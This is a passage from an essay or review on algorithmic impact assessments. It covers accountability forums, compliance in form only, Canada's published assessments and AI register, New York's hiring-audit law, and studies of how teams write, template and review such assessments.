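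Part of this supports Kaminski and Malgieri, because a family can't discover a bias that is visible only across a whole population. Someone with access to everybody's results has to look for it and write it down. But Edwards and Veale also state that DPIAs do not replace explanations, and their warning applies to layered explanations as much as to simple ones. A family could receive every layer and still have nobody to appeal to. The council's longer letter to the Smiths avoids the fallacy mainly because it offers them a review by someone who can send the child home, and its account of the council's mitigations would not have been enough on its own.

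Edwards and Veale may underrate how much a good explanation can help one person. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that explanations can serve many purposes without describing a system's internal logic. The Smiths didn't need to understand logistic regression to see how much two phone calls had raised their score. The family may also know things that no systemic check would find, such as a quarrel with a neighbour. If the council sends an explanation with every decision, nobody has to request one.

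This reduces the parents' burden but does not remove it, because they still have to make the challenge and can correct errors only in their own file. Edwards and Veale accept that individual rights "deserve a firm place in the toolbox", so the disagreement is about how much to expect from them. The Smiths' case suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the parents dispute the referrals and somebody with access to all the files finds out how many other families have the same problem.

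If Edwards and Veale are right, few people will ask for explanations, and those who do will rarely get a different result unless a lawyer or a campaigning organisation helps them. People might even become more satisfied after reading a fuller explanation while the decisions stayed the same, which would be a clear case of the transparency fallacy. Their argument would be weaker if people who received specific explanations got wrong decisions overturned more often than similar people who received vague ones. Stewart's figures on court cases are weak evidence that this happens.

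### Who can demand an answer

Researchers connected with Data & Society, an institute in New York, raise a more basic question about what goes into the record by distinguishing impacts from harms. In an example from the institute's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), hiring software makes errors at different rates for men and women. The difference in error rates is the impact, and a person's unfair exclusion from a job is the harm. An organisation can measure error rates on its own computers, but the harm occurs in the lives of the people excluded.

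Environmental assessments have the same gap, since they measure pollutants in a river but not the illness they cause or the lost pleasure of swimming there. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the kinds of expertise needed to connect the two. A chemist knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a doctor knows what it does to the body, and a psychologist knows how children exposed to it learn.

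Somebody therefore has to decide which measurements will represent which harms. Metcalf and colleagues argue that people with unequal power negotiate this choice, and that those who suffer most tend to have the least say. The impacts assessed are likely to be ones engineers already know how to measure, such as differences in error rates. Data & Society add that a system can do harm while working as its designers specified. Accurate facial recognition could deter people from joining a protest, and an accuracy test would not detect that.

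An impact assessment can leave out serious harm. In 2018 Facebook worked with the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility to assess its human rights impact in Myanmar, after a conflict in which about 650,000 Rohingya refugees fled to Bangladesh. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants followed the established categories of human rights and found impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression, but did not mention the refugee crisis. The assessment and public pressure together led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the military, but no outside body had the power to use the assessment to require anything more.

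Metcalf and colleagues think this missing body matters as much as the missing harm. They use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which has five parts: an actor who gives an account, a forum that judges it, a structured relationship between the two, criteria for the judgement, and consequences. In their view, an assessment produces no accountability unless the forum can order changes or provide a remedy. An organisation that judges its own assessment is both actor and forum. The respite-care council is close to that position if its own staff both write the record and decide whether it is good enough. Consulting the public would not necessarily help because, as Watkins and colleagues observe, people can take part in an assessment without being able to hold anyone to account.

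Metcalf and colleagues also describe a problem they call the "assessor's regress". If someone asks the council how it knows that its assessment covers the harms that matter, it can answer that the assessment found the possible harms. If then asked how it knows which harms are possible, it can only point to the assessment again. More assessment by the same people can't resolve this circular reasoning. Metcalf and colleagues believe that a legitimate forum can, if developers, regulators, affected communities and independent investigators work together until they agree that the list of harms is adequate.

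Their own paper contains evidence against the strictest version of this view. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and colleagues showed that commercial facial recognition was significantly less accurate for people with darker skin, and least accurate for darker-skinned women. The researchers had no authority over the companies, but a year later Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the products audited in Gender Shades had become significantly less biased than products it had not covered. Bad publicity seems to have partly served the purpose of a forum.

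But publicity works best on well-known companies with reputations to lose, and few newspapers would follow a council's respite-care model for long. Outside auditors also usually lack access to design documents and can't order changes. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that a record needs an outside reader who can apply pressure, legally or otherwise. That condition is still hard for the 2020 guidance to meet, because it asks an organisation to use its record to explain itself to people who may have no way to apply pressure.

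Researchers can test how much the forum that reviews a record matters, because different organisations use similar questionnaires under very different supervision. If Metcalf and colleagues are right, the same questions should lead to more changes where a regulator, court or funder can stop the project than where the organisation reviews itself. Records that nobody outside the organisation reviews should also focus increasingly on what is easy to count, and harms to people with little influence should come to light mostly through journalists, lawsuits or protests. If voluntary, unpublished records change designs just as often as those that a regulator examines, the forum matters less than Metcalf and colleagues believe.

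### Compliance in form only

The argument for early reflection also depends on the team being willing to act on what it finds. Selbst explains why a team may be unwilling, even where the law requires an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). The people who build a system know most about it, so any such law has to leave much of the assessment to their judgement, which gives companies "room to undermine the AIA requirements".

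This can happen without bad faith. People in a company tend to translate a legal duty into terms the company already uses, such as cost, reputation and the risk of a lawsuit. Scholars call this legal managerialism. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to discrimination law. The law was vague, so employers decided for themselves what compliance meant, and set up diversity offices and training. These often did little about discrimination, but people came to treat their existence as compliance, and eventually judges did too. The same could easily happen with an impact record, because its questions are deliberately open and a completed form is easy to show to a court.

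Requiring an impact assessment does not necessarily prevent harm. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the model for most later assessments, had ambitious environmental goals, but the Supreme Court held that its duties were essentially procedural. An agency that properly assessed a harmful project could still approve it. Selbst writes mainly about companies but notes that public agencies also reinterpret duties to suit their main mission. A council, for example, might interpret its duties in ways that help it stay within budget or pass an inspection.

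The main reason for optimism is that some organisations do more than the law requires. Selbst's examples include pulp mills that spent heavily on reducing smells they were legally free to produce, and Apple's decision to make apps ask permission before tracking people. In trucking, researchers found that large fleets with recognisable names were more likely to make such efforts than small firms under fierce competition. Committed individuals inside a company also influence how much it does. Companies copy one another, so a few leaders might raise the standard of a whole industry, but companies can also copy ways of doing the minimum.

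Selbst concludes that assessments will improve designs only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". That seriously limits the argument for early reflection, because those organisations probably need the questions least.

Selbst proposes that the law specify which harms count and some minimum outcomes, and leave the rest open. For the children's model, an inspector could easily check a rule that nobody may remove a child without an assessment signed before the social worker saw the score, but could not check a duty to consider families' wellbeing in the same way. The drawback is that companies facing many precise rules may aim only to pass inspections and treat the regulator as an opponent, and so lose any wish to do more.

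Selbst thinks the documents are worth having even when the assessment doesn't improve the design. A rejected job applicant's lawyer could use them to find out why the employer chose its target and whether it tested alternatives. Regulators could learn from many assessments which choices tend to cause harm, and Selbst argues that they could do so without full compliance. That is plausible for questions with factual answers, such as which data sets the team considered, but a regulator would learn very little from pages of reassurance.

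The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, is more pessimistic. It sees audits, impact assessments and access to company data becoming the main policy response to the harms of AI, with the technology industry taking a leading role in auditing. It warns that audits "take focus away from more structural responses", and impact records could do the same. For example, a council might spend a year documenting a model that it should have rejected at the start. Selbst partly agrees, accepting that some uses, such as facial recognition, may need stronger rules straight away.

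If Selbst is right about compliance in form only, completed records will be common but will repeat much of the same wording across systems. Answers will be least detailed where the question is vague and an honest answer would be expensive. Some entries will be dated after the decisions they were supposed to inform, and many will focus more on risks to the organisation than on risks to people. The better records should come from organisations with a public reputation to protect or a committed manager. Counting completed forms can't test these predictions, because teams that take the questions seriously complete them too. Researchers would need to know what a team planned before it answered the questions and what it built afterwards.

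## What published records contain

Selbst's predictions about compliance in form only are easiest to check against published records, because anyone can compare their wording. But these records are an imperfect guide to the work behind them. A team may reflect carefully and publish almost none of it, or fill in every box after making all its decisions. Research on older kinds of assessment suggests that filling in the record late is common. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, reports that governments often do only minimal impact assessments, and that the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start their regulatory assessments late.

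The largest counts are of model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) used keyword searches to sort the contents of 32,111 cards, and found a section on limitations in 17.4% and one on environmental impact in 2.0%, compared with 74.3% for training. Software apparently wrote about 85% of the environmental sections, so a completed section doesn't prove that anyone thought about the subject.

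Newer counts are similar but not directly comparable. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what a model is made from, for about 98,000 Hugging Face models. It found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a risk assessment for 9.8%. The field for ethical considerations was always empty, probably more because of how software fills in these lists than because of the developers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

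Model cards are also written by people removed from those a system affects. A developer who uploads a general model may not know that a council will use it to rank families. Canada has the largest body of published records from the organisations that make the decisions.

### Canada's assessments: how many, and how current

Canadian departments had published 22 algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Open Government Portal, the federal website for these documents, lists a later one from November 2024 for a border reporting app. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) covers a tool that helps staff with public servants' pay cases.

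Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada is one of the main publishers of AIAs. It had released seven by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. It rated its systems for visitor visas and for partners already living in Canada at Level II, or moderate impact. A benefits system discussed below is rated Level I. Three ratings are too few to tell how the rest are distributed.

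It is harder to find out how many AIAs departments have revised. The Open Government Portal gives each one a release date and a modification date, but a new modification date may reflect only a change to the web page. Four AIAs from three departments and agencies have modification dates between 20 and 22 November 2024, and so does the page for the blank questionnaire, so these dates probably come from website maintenance. Other modification dates are more scattered. The one for the border reporting app, February 2026, could reflect a re-assessment or a corrected typing error. A changed impact level would be better evidence because, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a department can change the level only by completing a new AIA.

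Some systems have no AIA. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine immigration tools that automate part of a decision, and the department has completed AIAs for eight. The exception is the electronic travel authorisation, which needs no AIA because it is older than the requirement. Yet it is one of only two tools on the list that give some applicants final approval without an officer. The department also marks four of its nine sorting tools "Not required", reasoning that assigning a file to an officer neither makes nor recommends a decision.

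### One assessment from start to finish

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a 20-page form about a model for Employment Insurance, the benefit for people who lose their jobs. When new information arrives about an old claim, staff recalculate the benefit to see whether the department paid too little, too much or the right amount. About 300,000 recalculations come up each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts the result of each one, so the department can close the cases where it expects no change and give the others to officers.

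The form describes only one concrete harm to a claimant. Under economic interests, the department wrote that the "worst-case scenario" is a claim eligible for a higher rate that the model classifies as having no change. This would happen if the department had underpaid a woman and the model wrongly predicted no change.

She would also find two relevant mitigations. Staff randomly check claims with no predicted change, and an officer will do the recalculation if a client asks about the file. The department doesn't disclose how many files staff check, how many errors they have found or what error rate would make it stop using the model. The recalculation is a remedy, but she has to know that she needs it. At Level I, the directive doesn't require the department to notify her, so she may never learn that a model helped to close her file.

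The accuracy figure is also ambiguous. According to the form, the model "accurately identifies claims with no change" 90% of the time. If this is the model's precision, the department had underpaid or overpaid about ten of every 100 people whose cases the model marked "no change". If it is the recall, it doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model missed. The claimant needs the precision, but she can't tell from the form whether the 90% is that figure.

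Much of the rest is what Selbst predicted. The department gave the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical tasks, as its answer to six questions. The paragraph makes some sense as an answer to the three about expected benefits and the reasons for automating. The other three are about why the effects on people will be brief, why their rights and freedoms will hardly suffer, and why the same is true of their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The paragraph doesn't answer any of these. The department reused a second paragraph, about reducing the inventory of claims, to explain why the model would have little effect on people's health and why it would have little effect on ecosystems.

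Employment and Social Development Canada reported no trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, although closing files based on a prediction gives up some accuracy for speed. It consulted nobody outside the government. It said the system will interface with other IT systems, but later received a mitigation point for keeping the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. There may be an explanation, but the form has no space for one.

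This AIA describes the harm the department foresaw in one sentence and its mitigations in two, which is more than most laws would entitle a decision recipient to. She couldn't learn from it how much harm remained. Because the form has no date, she also couldn't tell whether the department had thought of the problem before it closed her file.

The department may have done better work than it published. It answered that it has documented processes for testing the data for bias and for managing outdated data, but that neither is public. Those documents might contain the numbers she needs. With them, an officer could write her a letter like the one the council sent the Smiths. The AIA alone isn't enough for that, particularly as the department answered that the system can't produce reasons for its decisions.

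This form is only one example, and it is undemanding because its system is at the lowest level. But *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes a similar criticism of the AIA for a Canadian tool that assesses employee reviews. The paper found little discussion of why the system might do harm, and mitigation questions that asked only whether the department had documented processes for unexpected impacts.

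### A visa assessment and the applicants' questions

The AIA for sorting visitor visa applications from overseas gives more detail about its safeguards. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, coded the AIA and its published peer review under the headings of bureaucratic processes, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers read those in the three groups specifically about these visas, about 5% of the total.

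The immigration department wrote in the AIA that the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuses anyone, and that officers don't see its analysis. Both are specific mitigations that an officer could explain in a letter. The department was much vaguer about how the system sorts applications into tiers. Only nine of the AIA's 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, as Das and colleagues point out. The department also reported bias tests and logs of overrides, but it repeatedly noted that many of these materials are not public.

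The peer review, by Canada's National Research Council, describes the model in more detail, identifying it as a decision tree, a series of branching rules that people can follow. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The reason for this design choice is on record, although no applicant in the posts seems to have benefited from it.

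On Reddit, applicants try to work out the criteria from one another's results. One asks why officials cited insufficient funds when they refused a transit visa to a friend who had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others compare waiting times, which one says have risen from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wonders whether to apply again for her parents, whom she needs with her when the baby arrives.

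The department assessed the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because officers make every decision to refuse an application. That reasoning is sound for refusals but doesn't address waiting. The study doesn't establish that the sorting system delayed or disadvantaged any of these people, and those who post on Reddit are probably more worried than most applicants. Still, delay is an obvious concern with a system that decides how applications move through an office, and Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment doesn't cover it adequately.

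### Public registers

Registers cover many more systems than AIAs but give less detail about each. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 of its systems, from 42 departments and agencies. Government staff use 86% of the systems internally, mainly for efficiency. About 21% use personal information, and 24% of entries don't specify their data.

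The register has fields for a system's capabilities, data sources, supplier and results, but the researchers list none for harms or mitigations. They found that some departments described a system as a pilot or an experiment, while others mentioned no limitations, even for tasks such as classification, where errors are certain. Departments rarely described how they train staff to recognise those errors. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the group settled disagreements without measuring how often coders agreed, so the judgements about what is missing are less reliable than the figures taken directly from the register's fields.

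The register also includes the Employment Insurance model. Das and colleagues quote its description, "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change", which is worded as though the prediction were always right. A claimant who read only that would not learn about the worst case in the AIA. The gaps may partly reflect haste, since the OECD describes the register as an early version that officials compiled from existing sources, including AIAs, parliamentary answers and access to information requests.

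The UK's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies complete for an online repository. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the British and Chinese systems, describes the UK's as self-declared transparency without review or verification. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping its records accurate, complete and current. In Metcalf and colleagues' terms, the organisation both gives the account and judges it. The number of records in the repository therefore measures how many tools public bodies have declared, but not whether anyone has checked the records' contents.

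Other European registers differ in the information they collect. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports that the Dutch national standard has a section on responsible use, whereas Norway's overview lists projects but has no published definitions of its fields. It also cites Leslie and Selman's 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions, which found that no country had legally enforceable, comprehensive disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

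### New York's hiring audits

New York City went further with Local Law 144, which has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates or employees, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

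The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio is easy to publish and compare, and a candidate can understand it without knowing how the tool works.

Few employers published an audit at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its software, or may not use any such software. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't calculate a compliance rate from the number of audits.

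The published ratios are also hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules don't specify whether the auditor tests the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. Two employers could therefore report the same ratio, one for its software and the other for its whole hiring process. The rules also call for historical data, and employers that never recorded candidates' demographics may have too little for a statistically significant result.

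In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected and analysed audits done under the law, and also identified problems with the data's reliability and with which demographic groups the tests include. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that has built software to help employers comply, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but their concerns about the data are consistent with the other paper's.

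Local Law 144 does not require an employer to do anything about a disparity. A rejected candidate who finds the audit can see how people of the same sex or race fared on average, but the employer need not publish whether or how it tried to improve the ratio. An employer could report a ratio of 0.5 every year and still comply with this law, although other discrimination laws might apply.

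## Studies of teams that write impact assessments

Researchers who interview teams, read their internal assessments or set them exercises can learn more about the teams' work than they could from a published form. So far they have learned a fair amount about whether teams foresee harms, but much less about whether teams return to the record or change anything because of it.

### One company's 107 assessments

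In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 internal assessments at an audio-streaming company that operates in more than 180 countries. Each assessment covered a different system for recommending music and podcasts, personalising the service or managing subscriptions. They also interviewed eight employees, some of whom had helped teams with their assessments. The form had more than two dozen questions, including one about realistic worst cases and one about what the team had already changed.

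The teams described many specific harms. One system made compilations only for artists who had released a minimum number of tracks, so musicians with small catalogues got none. Errors could end the subscriptions of genuine customers, or flag people from particular groups as likely abusers and make them verify their accounts again. Listeners in countries where the company had little data could get worse recommendations. Entries like these are more useful than a general warning about bias because an engineer can check each one.

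It is harder to know what the teams missed. The company had trained them on a framework by the researcher Kate Crawford, which distinguishes unfair shares of opportunities or resources from demeaning portrayals of groups. Most of the harms they described fit those categories. The training probably helped them notice such harms, but it may also have discouraged them from looking for others. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that the process did not directly involve people who might have experienced the harms, so no musician or listener could add to the list. Teams also struggled to anticipate harms when several systems contributed to a single result, because they couldn't see the whole process.

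Knowing about a harm was often not enough to deal with it. Ashar and colleagues group the obstacles under methods, infrastructure and resources. Teams did not know how to measure fairness, or how large a gap between groups should prompt them to act. Some had inherited old software in a reorganisation and knew little about how it worked. Others relied on data from another team and couldn't persuade that team to fix a problem. Even teams that knew what to test often lacked the time and engineers to do it. Other commitments tended to come first until responsibility work became a company-wide priority.

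A better questionnaire would solve few of these problems. For example, the Ministry of Justice's form includes questions about thresholds, but the streaming company's teams wanted someone to tell them what a sensible threshold would be.

In the interviews, staff who felt they had to complete the form because it was "the right thing to do" were not always motivated, especially if they saw it as overhead. Achievable tasks, recognition from leaders and credit in performance reviews helped more. This complicates Selbst's view that assessments work in organisations motivated by social obligation, since an organisation with good intentions may still get poor assessments if its managers give nobody time or credit for the work.

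### The same pressures elsewhere

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, found similar pressures at other companies. They interviewed 25 researchers who work for private firms and publish their results about how they deal with the harm their research might do. Four things shaped the answers: the researchers' relationship with product teams, company cultures that put innovation and speed first, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of support for assessing it. So the streaming company is probably not the only one where teams lack time and support.

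Requiring people to write about impacts doesn't ensure that they do it well. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Ashurst and colleagues that found uneven results. The conference replaced the requirement with a more flexible checklist in 2021.

In Britain, the ICO asked 56 organisations about the 2020 guidance during its first year. They found it clear and useful but long, according to Hackston, and some thought it suited large organisations better than small ones. Organisations without the skills to build and support an AI system themselves, which would include many councils, seemed to need extra help.

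Hackston concluded that the guidance was having "a material impact" on the organisations consulted. The ICO gave no figures to support this, such as the number of organisations that kept a record of impacts, told anyone about a mitigation or changed a system. The review is better evidence that people liked the guidance than that they followed it.

### Trials of better templates

A clearer form might help teams that are short of time use that time well. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues developed a template with sections on a system's use, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance. Fourteen AI practitioners and six compliance experts commented on successive drafts in half-hour sessions. A researcher and a designer then answered 32 prompts about a real app that assists people in meetings, and the research team turned their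 answers into a finished report.

Eight practitioners and five compliance experts read the new report and a version with a more conventional layout, then rated both from 1 to 5 on twelve statements. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in coverage. Both versions scored well on ease of use.

The trial mainly tested presentation, because the two reports had largely the same content. The new report also listed the app's benefits, which the conventional one left out, so readers had an obvious reason to call it more complete. Readers were judging a report that other people had filled in, so their ratings can't show whether a team using the template would find more harms, or more serious ones.

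Most of the readers may also have been rating their own work. Bogucka and colleagues present the eight practitioners among them as new participants, but list them with the same ages, specialisms and job titles as eight of the people who had helped design the template. This may be a mistake in the table.

Deng and colleagues also developed a template, the Societal Impact Assessment. It has the same initials as The Alan Turing Institute's SIA but is a separate document for industry researchers. The 25 interviewees helped design it, along with 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company then tried it in a one-week study, which revealed strengths and limitations in the template. Interns are well placed to notice confusing instructions, but they rarely have the authority to stop a project, and a week is too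 short to show whether the harms they predicted will happen.

The wording of a form seems to matter. Bogucka and colleagues cite a classroom study by Johnson and Heidari in which students played different roles in an organisation and used three existing templates. The choice of template affected how they saw the risks and whom they held responsible. This gives some support to the worry that the wording of some of the Ministry of Justice's questions encourages reassuring answers. The effect could be larger or smaller at work, where teams, unlike these students, have deadlines and budgets to protect.

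Even small trials like these are unusual. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

### Software that suggests harms

Six of the people who evaluated Bogucka and colleagues' template wanted software to help fill it in. Several research tools already use large language models for this kind of work. When people write prompts for an AI application, Farsight shows them a branching diagram of who might be affected and how. RiskRAG generates a list of risks from information about a model. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, reviewed eight such tools and found that all were designed to help individuals rather than teams discussing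 the harms together.

They built a tool for teams and compared teams that used it with teams that worked without one. The first version interrupted with a new idea every five to seven minutes, which people in the design workshops found intrusive and even "patronising". The final version gave help only on request. It could give hints, refine the team's ideas, sort notes into groups and look up real incidents involving similar systems.

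In the comparison, 54 people took part in ten workshops. Some groups considered a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and others considered an AI system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Govers and colleagues counted benefits, risks and mitigations together as "impacts", but the separate figures for each are more informative.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
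|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| **Total** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |

The groups with AI listed 48% more impacts for the chatbot. For the kidney system, the increase was 41% by these counts, although the paper's text gives 22%. The groups with AI listed only 20% more risks for the chatbot and about 10% more for the kidney system. About half of the extra chatbot entries were benefits, and three-quarters of the extra kidney entries were mitigations. The tool therefore helped groups more with other parts of the record than with foreseeing harm.

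Govers and colleagues had five people rate each entry. For the chatbot, the raters found the AI-assisted groups' risks more plausible, likely and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, they found the AI-assisted groups' risks somewhat more specific to that use and their mitigations slightly more effective (3.85 out of 5, against 3.68). The other ratings of risks and mitigations were about the same.

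These results are tentative. The ten workshops covered ten combinations of system, brainstorming method and AI help, apparently with only one group for each, so one well-informed or talkative group could account for much of a difference. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and weren't required to have any medical background, so they may have overlooked harms that would have been obvious to a transplant nurse or a patient. The workshops used the language model GPT-4.1 in June and July 2025, and the much more capable models released since then might do better on a specialised medical system.

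The risks that people thought of themselves were more often about long-term effects and society as a whole, whereas the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. People's backgrounds also influenced their ideas. A policy worker, for example, suggested approvals for chatbots like those for new medicines. This fits the complaint in *Opportunities and challenges of multidisciplinary algorithmic impact assessments* (Becerra Sandoval, Jing and colleagues, 2025) that people have mostly evaluated computer systems from a single discipline's viewpoint. A team of engineers with an AI assistant might produce a long list of risks that are still mostly about engineering.

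The tool could also make people less careful. One participant reported that under time pressure the group became "less critical of what the tool said". After the chatbot workshops, people who had used the AI felt less anxious about being responsible for such a product and more comfortable using or recommending it, even though their groups had listed more of the chatbot's risks. Perhaps finding mitigations reassured them. That would be reasonable if someone were going to implement the mitigations, but nobody in the workshops was building the chatbot or the kidney system.

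The streaming company's teams had already identified harms that they lacked the time or methods to address, so a longer list might not have helped them. Suggested mitigations might have helped more, provided somebody checked whether they would work in the teams' own systems.

### Reviews by outsiders

A team can also ask an outsider to review its work. Kim and colleagues designed a procedure for this, based partly on accountancy. A trained reviewer interviews people at every level, from senior leaders to those who use the system, and collects data and documents. For each aspect of the project, the reviewer then grades how the team worked and the result separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends improvements.

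The researchers tried the interviews and grading on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about a tool that tagged business documents. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a model meant to improve how the agency allocates housing assistance. Three of the seven were the model's intended users.

The reviewers learned things that a team might not volunteer on a form. The firm had built its tool partly because leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the staff who would use it, and its designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The firm's staff could apparently speak quite frankly about whether the tool had been worth building when an outsider asked. At the agency, one intended user wanted to know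 how the model would affect people later on but had no way to find out.

The reviewers interviewed nobody who needed housing, although the procedure includes affected communities. One of the agency's staff doubted that such people would understand the questions. The reviewers also didn't collect the systems' data, test results or documentation, so they relied on what staff told them. Six experts in AI assurance and auditing thought the procedure sound, but they judged it mainly from a ten-minute presentation. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such a review.

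*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) introduces an audit for projects that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability. Of these methods, it is the closest to the first part of an impact record, which states the project's purpose. The auditors ask what the project is for, how its owners expect to achieve that, why they need AI to do it and whether they prepared for possible harms. They ask 218 questions across four core interviews, two with an organisational lead and two with a technical lead, and may also interview users or affected people. They then rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-step scale from green to red, so that people outside the project can understand and debate the result.

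When they submitted the paper, Züger and colleagues had tested the method on a project at their own institute and completed two further audits. They planned 15 in total. They describe what they learned about adapting the questions but not how the projects scored, so it is too early to say whether the audits find harms that the projects' owners had missed.

Both kinds of review need the organisation's consent, and in neither can the reviewer order changes, so the reviewer is only partly a forum in Metcalf and colleagues' sense. An organisation that expects a bad result can refuse to take part, or accept the report and do nothing.

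### After the form is complete

None of these researchers checked whether teams returned to their records after launch to compare what they had expected with what had happened. Ashar and colleagues had 107 assessments, but these were of different systems, so they could not compare earlier and later assessments of the same one. One compliance expert told Bogucka and colleagues that teams should complete the template again whenever the social context changes. The expert gave the example of a national system for predicting certain groups' chances of finding work, which became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic because its makers had not foreseen such a risk. The example is a good argument for reassessment, but it doesn't show whether teams do it.

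The two reviews by Kim and colleagues suggest that returning to a decision is hard partly because staff change and time passes. The housing model had passed through three teams, and the firm had brought in a leader who had no part in the original decision to build its tool. One person at the agency struggled to answer questions about work done long before. A dated record could preserve what earlier staff knew, but the reviewers didn't collect documentation, so they couldn't tell whether either organisation had such a record or whether anybody had used it.

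There is a little more evidence about whether assessments lead to changes. When asked what they had done or could do about potential harms, the streaming company's teams mentioned removing inputs or data from models, retraining them, testing for differences between demographic groups and changing how the company chose the pool of content to recommend. Ashar and colleagues also credit the assessments with better recommendations and search, extra safety mechanisms and less use of personal data. Removing an input or retraining a model changes the design itself, so this is the best evidence in any of these studies that a completed assessment can affect a system.

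This evidence is still weak. Ashar and colleagues do not report how many of the 107 teams made a change, and they do not separate completed work from planned work. Some of the work might have happened anyway, since a streaming service has commercial reasons to improve its search. The researchers had also helped conduct the assessments, so they had an interest in finding that the process worked. They do acknowledge that assessments don't always produce momentum or solutions.

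The clearest example of a cancelled system is the firm's document-tagging tool, which users received badly in testing and the firm never deployed. This happened before the outside reviewers arrived, so their assessment can't have been the cause. Kim and colleagues argue that a review at the start would have made the failure less costly. They may be right, because a few conversations with the intended users might have revealed the problem. But the firm's leaders had pushed ahead despite poor evidence that the tool would work, and they could have ignored a review too.

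Kim and colleagues say that a true test of effectiveness would require a randomised study in which researchers help organisations carry out the recommendations and follow the systems over time. A company with a programme like the streaming service's could learn something useful sooner and for less money. It could list the changes each team promised in its assessment and check a year later which ones had reached the working system. It could also introduce the form to some teams a few months before others, in random order, and compare the changes made by teams that had completed it with those made by teams still waiting.

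## Experiments and surveys on how people respond

Even if a team foresees the right harms, reduces them and describes them honestly in a letter, the letter may not help the people who receive it. It could help in at least three ways: people may understand the system better, trust it more or think it fairer, or become able to get a wrong decision changed. The ICO's two purposes for an impact explanation are reassurance, which is about trust, and control, which depends on understanding and on having some way to act.

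These outcomes don't always go together. The Smiths might understand every line of the council's longer letter, trust the council less because of it, and win their review. If they received the shorter letter instead, they might find it comforting and never ask for a review.

### Understanding: a card against a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed an impact assessment into a short card and compared the card with a conventional report. The card gives a system's purpose, its risk level under the EU AI Act, its benefits, the data it uses and where to report a problem. It lists each risk beside its mitigations. It is also one of the few public formats with a place for residual harm, as it marks who still faces each risk after mitigation.

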